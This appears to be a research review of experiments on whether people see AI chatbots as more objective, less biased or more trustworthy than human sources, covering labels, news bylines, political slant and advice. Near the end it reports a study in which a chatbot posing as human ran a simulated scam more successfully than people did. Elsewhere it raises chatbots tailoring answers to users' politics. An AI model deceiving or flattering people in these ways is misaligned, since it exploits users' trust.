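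In *Label Over Logic?*, participants rated their trust in online comments at 3.69 with a human label, 2.88 with an AI label and 2.71 with no label. Compared with no label, the human label raised trust, while the AI label made no significant difference. Many apparent cases of distrust of AI could therefore be extra trust in humans, and researchers need an unlabelled group to tell the two apart.

### Why the debate experiments disagree

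Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because of the health topic, its personal relevance and a more cautious attitude to AI. The health topic is the best supported explanation. In the original experiment that both teams modelled their debates on, only 8.25% of participants discussed a conspiracy theory about health, and the most common subject was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. But nobody has yet run the same debate on health and non-health beliefs with the same labels, and the results for translations show that an AI label can also carry a penalty outside health.

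The effect of personal relevance is harder to assess because theories disagree about what it should be. According to standard accounts of persuasion, people who care about a subject examine the arguments closely and pay less attention to the source. Ballot and colleagues point to another theory, in which such people use the source as one more piece of evidence, so either a larger or a smaller label effect would fit some theory. Landrum and colleagues' experiment is a partial test, because participants judged advice about both eggs and chest pain. The human nurse's advantage was about the same for both, but the chest pain was a fictional patient's, and people might react differently to their own.

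There is little sign that label penalties have grown over time, as they should have if people have become more suspicious of AI. The penalties for AI-labelled headlines date from 2023 and the scientist's advantage from early 2024, while most of the studies that found no difference came later. In Ipsos' surveys, the share of people who trust AI not to discriminate was the same in 2025 as in 2024. Ballot and colleagues ran their experiment only once, so it cannot show whether the vaccine sceptics they recruited have become more suspicious of AI.

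The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues' confidence interval includes a 2.6-point advantage for the human label, and Gallegos and colleagues' interval includes a 2.9-point advantage. A true advantage of about that size would fit both results, though one experiment tested conversations and the other short messages. The way the researchers presented the human may explain some of the remaining difference, because a journalist with a backstory and typing errors is more clearly human than an unnamed expert.

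### When AI does seem less biased

Four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave the result that the "no agenda" explanation predicts. Participants read an argument against their own view on a policy issue, such as a case against vaccination for people in favour of it (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). Everyone on the same side read the same text, but some thought a person had written it and others an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI were more open to the opposing position, more willing to share the argument and less hostile to the other side. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

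These results may differ from the medical ones because the human sources were different. Tormala says people assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win. Nurses and scientists do not usually have that reputation.

However, *Artificial Influence?* also included a human opponent (the survey respondent who disagreed with the participant), and the ChatGPT label was not significantly more persuasive. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues measured openness rather than a change of belief. People might listen more willingly to an AI because it has no side, then judge its arguments as they would anyone else's.

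In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they had debated an AI moved closer to their opponent's view than those who thought they had debated a human. That belief may not have caused the shift, because participants were guessing after the debate, and some may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because it had persuaded them.

### The pattern across topics and dates

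The table compares the AI label with the human label, except for the headlines, where the comparison is with no label.

| Experiment | Date | Topic and human source | Result for the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Data from 2023 | News headlines, no label | Belief and sharing 2.66 points lower |
| German sunscreen experiment | Data from 2024 | Health, scientist | Less objective and less trustworthy |
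| Reis and colleagues | Published 2024 | Health, physician | Less reliable, equal interest in the tool |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Data from 2024 | Little-discussed policies, policy expert | No significant difference in persuasion |
| Boissin and colleagues | Published 2025 | Conspiracy theories and other beliefs, "expert" | No significant difference in persuasion |
| Lu and colleagues, in Walsh | Reported 2025 | Policy disputes, a person | Less biased, more openness |
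| Landrum and colleagues | Data from 2025 | Health, nurse | Less credible, no difference in political bias |
| Ballot and colleagues | Published 2026 | COVID-19 conspiracy theories, student, journalist or trainee social worker | Less neutral, less persuasive |

The results show no clear trend over time, but they vary by topic. The AI label does worst in health, where the human is often a trained professional, and best in political disputes. The results depend at least as much on what the researchers measured. People usually rate a source or its advice lower when it is labeled as AI, but the label often has no detectable effect on how far a message changes their beliefs. The clearest exceptions to this lack of effect on beliefs are in health.

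### What a label leaves out

Chatbots also have their own way of writing, which a label experiment holds constant. *LLM or Human?* summarizes several cases from earlier research in which people preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, then liked them less once they knew.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) varied the writing style and the label separately. Its 285 participants read financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum. The facts and recommendations were the same in each style, and the label was correct, false or missing. Without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on 8 of 10 measures. So an AI's style is not always an advantage, and style can affect ratings even when readers don't know the source.

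Labels also have little effect when they add no new information. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain notice that the adviser was an AI did not detectably change how objective it seemed. People who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI, and their opinion of it may come from months of use rather than from the word "AI".

Finally, the "human" in most of these experiments had a chatbot's abilities. In the COVID-19 debates, Claude supplied the arguments under both labels, so the supposed journalist in training could answer any conspiracy theory with relevant facts. A real trainee would have had to find those facts during the conversation and might have lost patience by the third round.

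## Ratings of political balance and of fairness

People with strong views on an issue tend to see neutral news coverage of it as slanted against them, a tendency psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the 1985 experiment that first described it, by Vallone, Ross and Lepper, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each side thought the reports favoured the other. Researchers have since found the effect many times, on topics from abortion to global warming, and a meta-analysis found that it was small to moderate in size, according to *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025).

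If partisans see hostility in a news story because they suspect the journalist of siding with their opponents, they should find the story fairer when a machine wrote it. But changing the author can also remove the perceived hostility for other reasons. Gunther and Liebhart gave partisans an article about genetically modified food. They found a strong hostile media effect among readers who thought a journalist had written it, and none among those who thought a student had. Students aren't known for being objective, so the effect may have disappeared because readers don't mind bias in an author whom few people will read. The same could be true of an unfamiliar news bot.

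### News with a machine's byline

In 2021, Cloudy, Banks and Bowman showed people a Facebook preview of a story about abortion, with a neutral headline and an AI named as the author. The AI byline strengthened participants' belief in the machine heuristic, and those with a stronger belief saw less hostile bias. The same team found further support in two experiments with 235 and 279 American adults (*AI journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias*, 2022). However, participants in the 2021 experiment saw only the headline, so they had no opposing arguments to object to.

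*The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment with political stories from Fox News and MSNBC, in which a machine byline made the stories seem less biased and therefore more credible. In another experiment it reviews, a byline shared by a human and a machine reduced perceived bias only among strong conservatives. NewsLab summarises a 2019 experiment in which stories with a shared byline were rated more credible than stories credited to either author alone.

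The two experiments in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* used a complete article with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. It carried the USA Today name and was credited to a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both. The AI byline lowered perceived hostile bias on a 7-point scale by 0.53 points (d ≈ 0.4) among 408 Americans in the first experiment and by 0.38 points (d ≈ 0.3) among 789 in the second. The shared byline had no significant overall effect in either experiment, which doesn't fit the earlier result favoring a human and machine together.

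These results support the perception claim, but the way the researchers measured bias may have made the AI look less biased. One question was whether the article's author opposed gun regulations. A reader could answer "no" for JAMIE because software has no opinions about guns, without finding the article itself any fairer. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited, mainly because they could not say who had written the article. The data were collected in September and November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

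The AI byline improved ratings most among people with negative attitudes to AI, and had no effect among those with positive attitudes. The researchers had predicted the reverse. They suggest that sceptics were pleasantly surprised that AI could write such a professional article. The result may instead come from a scoring error. According to the paper, the attitude scale ran from 1 for agreement to 7 for disagreement with statements such as "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind". If nobody reversed the scores before the analysis, the "positive" group was actually the negative one, and the result would match the prediction.

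Waddell's own experiment, from July 2023, found no reduction in perceived bias. Its 820 American participants read about the weather or the stock market under the byline of a reporter or an algorithm. Some versions gave only figures, while others added a contentious interpretation, for example that high temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies explained the rise in share prices.

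| Rating of the article (1 to 7) | Algorithm byline | Human byline | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 3.11 | 3.22 | No |
| Fair | 4.98 | 5.12 | No |
| Trustworthy | 4.69 | 4.96 | Yes |
| Authentic | 4.64 | 5.07 | Yes |

The contentious versions did not significantly change how the algorithm's byline affected credibility, though they should have given the algorithm more room to look neutral. Waddell also asked participants whether a story must be objective, or free of bias, if an algorithm wrote it. The average answer was 2.89 out of 7, so the typical reader rejected the machine heuristic when it was stated outright. "Must be" is strong wording, and some who rejected it may still think algorithms are usually less biased than journalists.

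Participants who saw less bias in the article found it more credible, but the algorithm byline did not make participants see less bias. Ballot and colleagues found a similar pattern in their COVID-19 debates.

Waddell's experiment also shows that readers easily overlook bylines. When the instructions said who had written the article, about 98% of participants remembered. Without that announcement, no more than 53% did, and the human author's advantage in trustworthiness disappeared. A small "written by AI" label under a newspaper's headlines should therefore have little effect, positive or negative, on many readers.

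The experiments differ too much in topic, wording and how they measured bias to show that ChatGPT ended machines' reputation for neutrality between 2022 and 2023. Results also conflicted before ChatGPT. Waddell cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments that found no overall difference in credibility between human and automated news. Political identity may explain some of the variation. Some of the studies that Ballot and colleagues cite found that Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were attributed to an AI, though another found that naming an AI as the source reduced hostile media bias in a general American sample.

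People may not trust a machine more even when it seems less biased. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, participants saw AI journalists as less biased than human journalists but trusted the humans more. *Does polarizing news become less polarizing when written by an AI?* tested whether a machine byline would weaken people's preference for news that confirms their opinions. Its 508 participants each received an article that either supported or contradicted their view, and the study found no evidence that the byline changed this preference.

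### How Americans rate the slant of chatbots' answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge what chatbots write about politics, whereas a byline experiment measures what people expect of a machine. They put 30 questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 language models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Then 10,007 people compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written which, and made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

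On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in all eight companies' models, while Democrats saw it in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, which on average were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that people thought OpenAI's o3 leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics and had no slant on the other three. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, had the second-strongest perceived left-wing slant.

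So people who read chatbots' political answers closely do not find them neutral just because a machine wrote them. But this does not show that people think chatbots are more biased than humans. The raters saw no answers by politicians or columnists, which might have seemed far more slanted. They also saw two answers side by side, and someone who reads only one may miss a slant that is obvious next to a more balanced answer.

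The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, one of Google's models gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. People had rated an earlier answer, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, as left-leaning; it called for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Harrison reports that users found the neutral answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model that wrote them.

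This is some of the better evidence that apparent neutrality produces trust, because the researchers made the answers more neutral and trust then rose. However, an answer with arguments from both sides is also more informative, and readers may have trusted it for that reason. The Polarization Research Lab adds that the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans, whose views the original answers had tended to oppose. Some of them may have cared more that the answers stopped opposing their views than that the answers were balanced.

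Hall addresses this suspicion in *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on a later round of ratings from late summer 2025. By then Grok, xAI's chatbot, seemed the most left-leaning of the major models, and only Google's Gemini had no noticeable slant. Republicans and Democrats each gave higher quality ratings to answers that leaned toward their own party than members of the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. Hall concludes that, on political questions, Americans want neutral answers more than answers that match their own views.

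### Even-handedness, its appearance and agreement

Hall's conclusion depends on what "without a slant" means to the person judging. An answer can be even-handed, it can seem even-handed, and it can agree with the reader. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how these are related. Let *s* be the slant of a text, from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), and let *p* be the reader's own position on the same scale. Suppose that readers judge slant partly by the distance from their own view:

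perceived slant = *s* − *k* × *p*

The value *k* is how strongly the reader's position affects the judgement. If *k* is 0.5, a balanced text (*s* = 0) looks like −1 to a reader on the right (+2) and like +1 to a reader on the left (−2). Each thinks it favours the other side, which is the hostile media effect. A left-leaning text (*s* = −1) looks neutral to the reader on the left and like −2 to the reader on the right.

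In this model, a text is even-handed when *s* = 0, agrees with the reader when *s* = *p*, and seems neutral to the reader when *s* = *k* × *p*. A text that seems neutral to a partisan therefore lies between real balance and the partisan's own opinion. Users who say their chatbot has no slant may be using one that leans moderately their way. A chatbot that adjusted to each user's politics could seem neutral to all of them, and Rathje and colleagues found that people see chatbots that agree with them as less biased.

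It makes sense to combine both parties' ratings, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did, because averaging over equal numbers of readers on each side cancels *p* out. In Hall's later round, even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models, though their own views should have hidden it. This suggests that agreement doesn't completely keep people from noticing slant. But if the quality comparison sorted answers by each rater's own judgement of slant, people probably half agreed with some of the answers they preferred as "unslanted".

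The model also assumes that politics has a neutral point, but Hall argues that contested questions of value have none. Companies have to choose some standard when they test their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies in which language models score answers for political bias, but Hall reports that such scores often differ from Americans' ratings. A chatbot could therefore pass its company's own test of even-handedness while many users consider it biased, or the reverse.

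Factual questions pose a different difficulty, because an answer in the middle can be wrong. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Google soon fixed the problem. Few people would have mistaken that answer for a fair one, but readers who already think the weaker side deserves more attention are more likely to mistake equal treatment for fairness.

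### A news chatbot with two sides on climate change

For *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built Infobot, a chatbot that offered eight headlines about climate change and summarised the articles users picked. Four articles supported the mainstream view, two described a secret plot, and two opposed climate "alarmism". Participants had to read at least four summaries before rating the chatbot.

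People who believe in conspiracy theories trusted Infobot more than other participants did. The researchers had expected the opposite, because such people tend to be distrustful and half of Infobot's articles came from mainstream sources. In the first study, 84 people with strong beliefs in conspiracy theories of all kinds rated their trust in it at an average of 5.48 out of 7, compared with 4.39 for 93 people with weak beliefs (d ≈ 0.7). In the second, the researchers selected people by their belief in conspiracy theories about climate change. The 23 believers gave an average of 5.54 and the 35 non-believers 4.54 (d ≈ 1.0).

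The second study is small but important because it avoids two problems with the first. In the first study, the two groups did not differ in whether they thought humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers much. The believers were also far younger, with about 60% aged 40 or under, compared with about a quarter of the others. In the second study the believers were, if anything, slightly older, so youthful enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain their trust. But 23 people are too few for a precise estimate.

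Dubey and colleagues suggest that believers feel the mainstream media leave out their views and so appreciate a source that includes them. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether participants thought Infobot was balanced. They had also told all participants in advance that such chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items". One statement in their trust questionnaire, "I am suspicious about this chatbot's intentions", is close to a question about an agenda, but they dropped it from their statistical model because the answers overlapped with those on perceived risk.

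The study also included no one-sided chatbot and no human editor offering the same eight articles, so the believers may have liked the articles, the balance, the machine or all of these. Infobot was a simple menu-based program, quite unlike ChatGPT, so the study is better evidence of how people react to a selection of news than of how they judge a chatbot's own arguments.

People who trusted Infobot did not necessarily engage with the other side. In the first study, believers chose mainstream articles about as often as non-believers did, but spent less time on three of the four. They spent an average of 13 seconds on one of them, compared with 30 for non-believers. They also read one of the alternative articles quickly, so they may have read faster in general or been less interested in the subject.

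In an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026), Dubey warned that the feature that made Infobot appealing could legitimise misinformation. Climate scientists are not evenly divided, so if Infobot had chosen its articles in proportion to the evidence, it might have had to drop most of the alternative ones. The believers would probably then have seen it as another biased outlet. Their high ratings are therefore a poor measure of the chatbot's fairness, and a developer who tried to maximise such ratings would have a reason to give weak claims more space than they deserve.

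### When a machine decides about people

Fairness has another meaning when a machine decides who gets a job or a loan. The person affected wants the decision-maker to be unprejudiced, to know the relevant facts, and to listen. Ipsos' questions about discrimination cover only prejudice.

In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee had participants read about decisions at work that either a manager or an algorithm had made. For tasks that seemed mechanical, such as assigning work or setting schedules, participants found the two equally fair. They attributed the manager's fairness to authority and the algorithm's to efficiency and objectivity. For hiring and evaluating staff, they found the algorithm less fair than the manager, partly because they thought it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements. So although perceived objectivity was one reason participants thought the algorithm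 was fair, they did not find it fairer than the manager for any of these tasks.

Newman, Fast and Harmon reached a similar conclusion about personnel decisions in 2020, in four laboratory experiments and a large one inside an organisation. People found an algorithm's decisions less fair than identical decisions by humans, because they thought the algorithm reduced them to numbers and ignored their circumstances.

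The result changes when people have grounds to expect prejudice from the human. Pethig and Kroenung (2023) ran three studies, with 1,107 participants, on how women choose between evaluators. Unemployed women were more likely to choose an algorithm to assess their chances of employment if the alternative was a man than if it was a woman. The third study suggested that this was because they considered the algorithm more objective than a male evaluator. This finding fits the "no agenda" explanation more closely than almost any other research, because people were more drawn to the algorithm when they expected more bias from the human. However, the studies measured choice rather than trust in general, and the women's belief could be mistaken, since algorithms trained on past decisions can reproduce discrimination against women.

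People also judge fairness by whether the outcome favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu tested this in 2020 with an algorithm that decided whether online workers would receive a special qualification. Participants rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against particular demographic groups.

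Experiments on whether people find machines fairer than humans must give both the same outcomes, or the more generous decision-maker will look fairer. Surveys avoid this problem when they ask people in advance whether an AI would weigh their interests more fairly, because respondents have not yet won or lost anything. But their answers don't show how they would judge the AI after it refused them a permit. The experiments also concern algorithms that only issue a decision, whereas a chatbot can explain its decision and respond to objections. That might address the complaint that machines ignore people's circumstances, but the chatbot might also change its decision to the one the user wanted.

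## Experiments that compare real chatbots with real people

Open comparisons replace the supposed human of a label experiment with a real one.

### A donation discussed with ChatGPT or a stranger

In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others did so with another participant, and a control group received no advice. After exclusions, the study had 572 participants, including those who served as advisers. The researchers told everyone that the study involved no deception, so people in the chats should have known whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot.

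Participants rated ChatGPT well above the human advisers on most measures. Rationality and trustworthiness are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | ChatGPT | Human adviser | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| How much the advice changed their mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
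| "This advisor tried to manipulate me" | 1.41 | 1.58 | −0.18 (not significant) |

With d = 0.92, if you randomly picked one person who had talked to ChatGPT and one who had talked to a human, the ChatGPT user would give their adviser the higher trustworthiness rating about 74 times in 100. Few studies of chatbots and human advisers find a gap this large.

The donations did not show the same pattern as the ratings. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as likely under the hypothesis that the two kinds of adviser have the same effect as under the hypothesis that their effects differ. But the averages are imprecise, and are compatible with ChatGPT leading people to give anywhere from about £8 less to about £3 more than they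 would after talking to a person.

The extra trust may still have influenced behaviour. When advisers named a sum, ChatGPT suggested an average of £36.70 and the humans £35.90. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice would therefore have given about as much as someone who followed a human's, so the donations can't be used to tell which adviser people relied on more. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the donation decision itself, outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. If it had argued for that in the chats, greater trust might have led to larger donations.

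### What produced the higher ratings

ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words and the human advisers wrote 64.5, although the human conversations lasted about a minute longer. ChatGPT also more often gave facts about the charity, stated its own preference and gave reasons for its recommendation. The human advisers had no special knowledge of charities, and some gave only short, low-effort replies.

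Participants also asked ChatGPT more questions about the facts and ethics of the decision, and more often asked it directly for advice. Asking more questions usually makes a conversation more useful, so some of the chatbot's advantage may have come from how people used it.

Everyone who talked to ChatGPT believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed that they had. When Maier and colleagues excluded the people who did not believe it, the main results were the same, but the small difference in how much people thought the advice had changed their mind was no longer significant. Excluding these people could also have biased the comparison, because people may have been more likely to believe that an adviser was human if the adviser wrote more naturally.

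Only two of the four items on the rationality scale mention objectivity, so ChatGPT's high rating on that scale does not establish that it seemed more objective. It probably did seem somewhat more objective, but an average of all four items cannot show by how much. Ratings of rationality and trustworthiness also correlated so strongly (0.80 for ChatGPT and 0.84 for humans) that participants may hardly have distinguished between them.

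The statement about manipulation comes closer to measuring whether people suspected an agenda, and ChatGPT had no clear advantage on it. Hardly anybody thought that either adviser had tried to manipulate them. A stranger with no connection to the charity has little reason to mislead anyone, so having no agenda could not have given the chatbot much of an advantage.

One correlation does fit the machine heuristic. Among people who talked to ChatGPT, those who thought it more rational also thought it less manipulative (a correlation of −0.40), while for the human advisers there was almost no such relationship (−0.04). We would expect this if people assume that a machine's logic goes with a lack of motives, but know that a logical human can still be manipulative. Of the 45 differences between correlations that the researchers tested, only this one remained significant after they corrected for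 the number of comparisons. But it came from an exploratory search, so it would need to be replicated before it could count as strong evidence.

### Investment advice from people and machines

*Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), an article on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, describes a series of investment experiments by researchers at City St George's, University of London, with more than 1,250 participants. Participants first said whether they would rather receive advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser and could revise their decision. Most preferred a human adviser, but they took the AI's advice into account as much as a human's.

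The preference for humans may have been mild. A poster by Musso (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, covers two experiments from the same university, probably the first in the series, with 138 and 578 participants. In the first experiment, the average preference was 56.8 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), fairly close to the neutral 50. The average weight on advice was 0.43, meaning that participants moved a little less than halfway from their own answer to the adviser's.

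The experiments show that a mild preference for humans hardly affects how people use advice once they have it. People with a strong preference did follow their favoured source more, so Musso (2024) goes too far in concluding, in a later abstract with the same title, that preference for an adviser and use of its advice are independent. Musso also found that people's stated intention to take advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did. Someone who would choose a human over an AI may still see no reason to ignore the AI's recommendation.

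These results are evidence against the idea that disliking AI protects people from its influence. They don't support the claim that people trust chatbots more than humans, since participants relied on the two equally. The poster doesn't specify whether the human's and the AI's recommendations differed. If they were the same, the experiments tested only the effect of labeling advice as human or AI.

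Other research finds that people favour humans when they have to act on advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in the second group.

By contrast, a chatbot had more influence than human advisers in an experiment at the University of Bayreuth. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two fictional index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they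 promoted, but significantly less.

The experiment also came close to directly testing the "no agenda" explanation. According to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), the researchers presented one chatbot as a "bank AI" and told participants that the bank could benefit financially from their choice. This did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. If people had followed the chatbot because they thought nobody stood to gain from its advice, the warning should have made them more cautious.

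This result has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have realised that the chatbot served the bank's interests and followed its advice anyway, because its arguments sounded good or because they expected it to know more about funds. That would be strong evidence against the "no agenda" explanation. Or they may have accepted that the bank had an interest but still thought of the chatbot as a neutral calculator, much as many people in the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys trust chatbots but not the companies behind them. In that case, perceived objectivity could still have played a role. Telling these explanations apart would require ratings of how objective the bank's chatbot seemed.

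DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about political slant did make ChatGPT less persuasive, but they were more pointed than the bank's disclosure. People may also take partisan bias more personally than commercial interest. Shoppers are also used to notices that a seller could profit, and may have learned to skip them.

Research on financial advice also suggests that a feeling of personal connection can matter more than neutrality. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment decisions, found that involving a human in an AI-based service benefited consumers largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing. The human served as a peripheral cue, a feature that affects how people receive advice without their weighing its content. If consumers had mainly wanted a source free of human motives, adding a human should have made the service less attractive.

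*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI, even though partners are not impartial. The main reasons were their emotional connection and the feeling that their partner cared about them. Giving the AI some human features could close the gap in trust, which is the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

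### Comparing the advice without the source

The chatbots in these experiments may owe their success to what they write, and several blind comparisons have favoured AI.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which researchers collected medical questions that verified physicians had answered on an online forum, and had an AI answer the same questions. Medical professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and also found the AI's answers more empathetic. Because of their medical training, these judges should have been less easily impressed than the average patient by answers that were fluent but wrong. But physicians may write less carefully to strangers on a forum than to their own patients.

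Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard for the human side by comparing moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher, including for trustworthiness. A columnist has time to think and an editor to correct mistakes, so carelessness on the human side is a less likely explanation for this result. The task still favoured the chatbot in one respect, because participants judged only the written advice and did not have to live with the consequences of following it.

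Wenger and colleagues also describe research that separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of being told who wrote it. In one study, participants wrote about a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a human or an AI. They rated the AI's replies higher on every measure, including how heard and understood they felt. But they rated replies lower when the label said an AI had written them, regardless of who really had. In another study, an AI wrote all the replies, and participants found those labeled as human more empathetic. The more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it.

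In the invented table in the first section, the AI's text likewise raises the ratings, while its name lowers them.

The label does not always have the same effect. Wenger and colleagues mention a study in which observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, whether or not the labels were accurate.

*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 participants exchanged messages with both a human and a chatbot pretending to be human, each running a simulated scam. Participants reported more trust in the chatbot, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. These percentages are only about ten people and four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

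Participants thought they were dealing with two people, so a belief that machines are neutral cannot explain this result. The chatbot was also no more objective than the human, since both had the same dishonest aim. Its advantage must have come from how it communicated.

### Swapping the labels on real answers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) varied both the real source of an answer and the label on it. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw another answer, from either an AI or a human, and could change their own. The researchers labelled this answer's source correctly in two of the four groups and incorrectly in the other two, with 50 participants in each group.

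The AI was an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, not a chatbot. It could not explain its answers or flatter anyone, so this experiment avoids many of the differences that complicate the comparison with ChatGPT. The table shows how often participants changed their answer after the other source disagreed.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 11.3% | 31.8% |
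| AI answers | 16.8% | 32.7% |

The label had a much larger effect than the actual source of the answers. Calling the source an AI made people switch about 18 percentage points more often (averaged over the two rows), while answers that really came from the AI made them switch about 3 points more often (averaged over the two columns). Participants who thought they were hearing from an AI followed human answers almost as often as the AI's.

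This is one of the clearest cases in which an AI label increases reliance, and it contradicts the idea that people always discount what they think a machine produced. The task partly explains why the result differs from those of the experiments on medical advice. Judging a set of faces doesn't require a good bedside manner, and participants saw the faces for only half a second, so they had reason to doubt their own answers. The researchers also described the AI as an algorithm trained for the task, while the human source was just another participant.

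That introduction makes perceived competence the more natural explanation. Neither source had anything to gain from calling a face sad, so participants had no agenda to worry about. They might have thought software was more objective because it has no moods to affect how it reads faces, but they could just as well have assumed that a trained algorithm is better at the task. The switching rates don't show which of these they believed.

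The AI's accuracy did not justify much extra reliance on it. The researchers had trained it on the answers of earlier participants, who were right about 63% of the time, and it was right about 66% of the time. It also exaggerated their slight tendency to see sadness. The earlier participants had called 53% of the sets more sad when only half were, and the AI called about 65% of new sets more sad.

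Participants gradually picked up this bias. They called 49.9% of the sets more sad before interacting with the AI and 61.4% in the last block of trials with it, even though they gave these answers before seeing the AI's. People who saw human answers labeled as human showed no such change. In the groups with false labels, the share rose less, to about 55% in each, so both the biased answers and the AI label seem to have contributed to the shift.

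In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot found that people could not tell how much a biased source had influenced them. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, one that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points, and one that made random errors. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures, the accurate algorithm had improved their judgement as much as the biased one had distorted it.

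This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which users explain why they trust chatbots. Someone who has slowly adopted a source's bias may stop noticing it, and the source may then seem more neutral than it did at first. However, the experiment used dots and faces, which are far from politics, and it did not measure whether perceived objectivity changed.

### Whom people choose to ask

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would advise whom. Outside the laboratory, people usually choose for themselves.

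Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang on professional advice. In one experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Some read that the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, and others that it was frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human rather than to AI, except when it was embarrassing.

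A second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers were. Participants favoured AI more when the researchers described it as highly skilled and when the problem was more embarrassing, such as being caught exaggerating one's professional qualifications. The two factors together predicted disclosure better than either did alone. People therefore weighed the value of expertise against the discomfort of being judged, and could choose the AI even when they thought the human was more competent.

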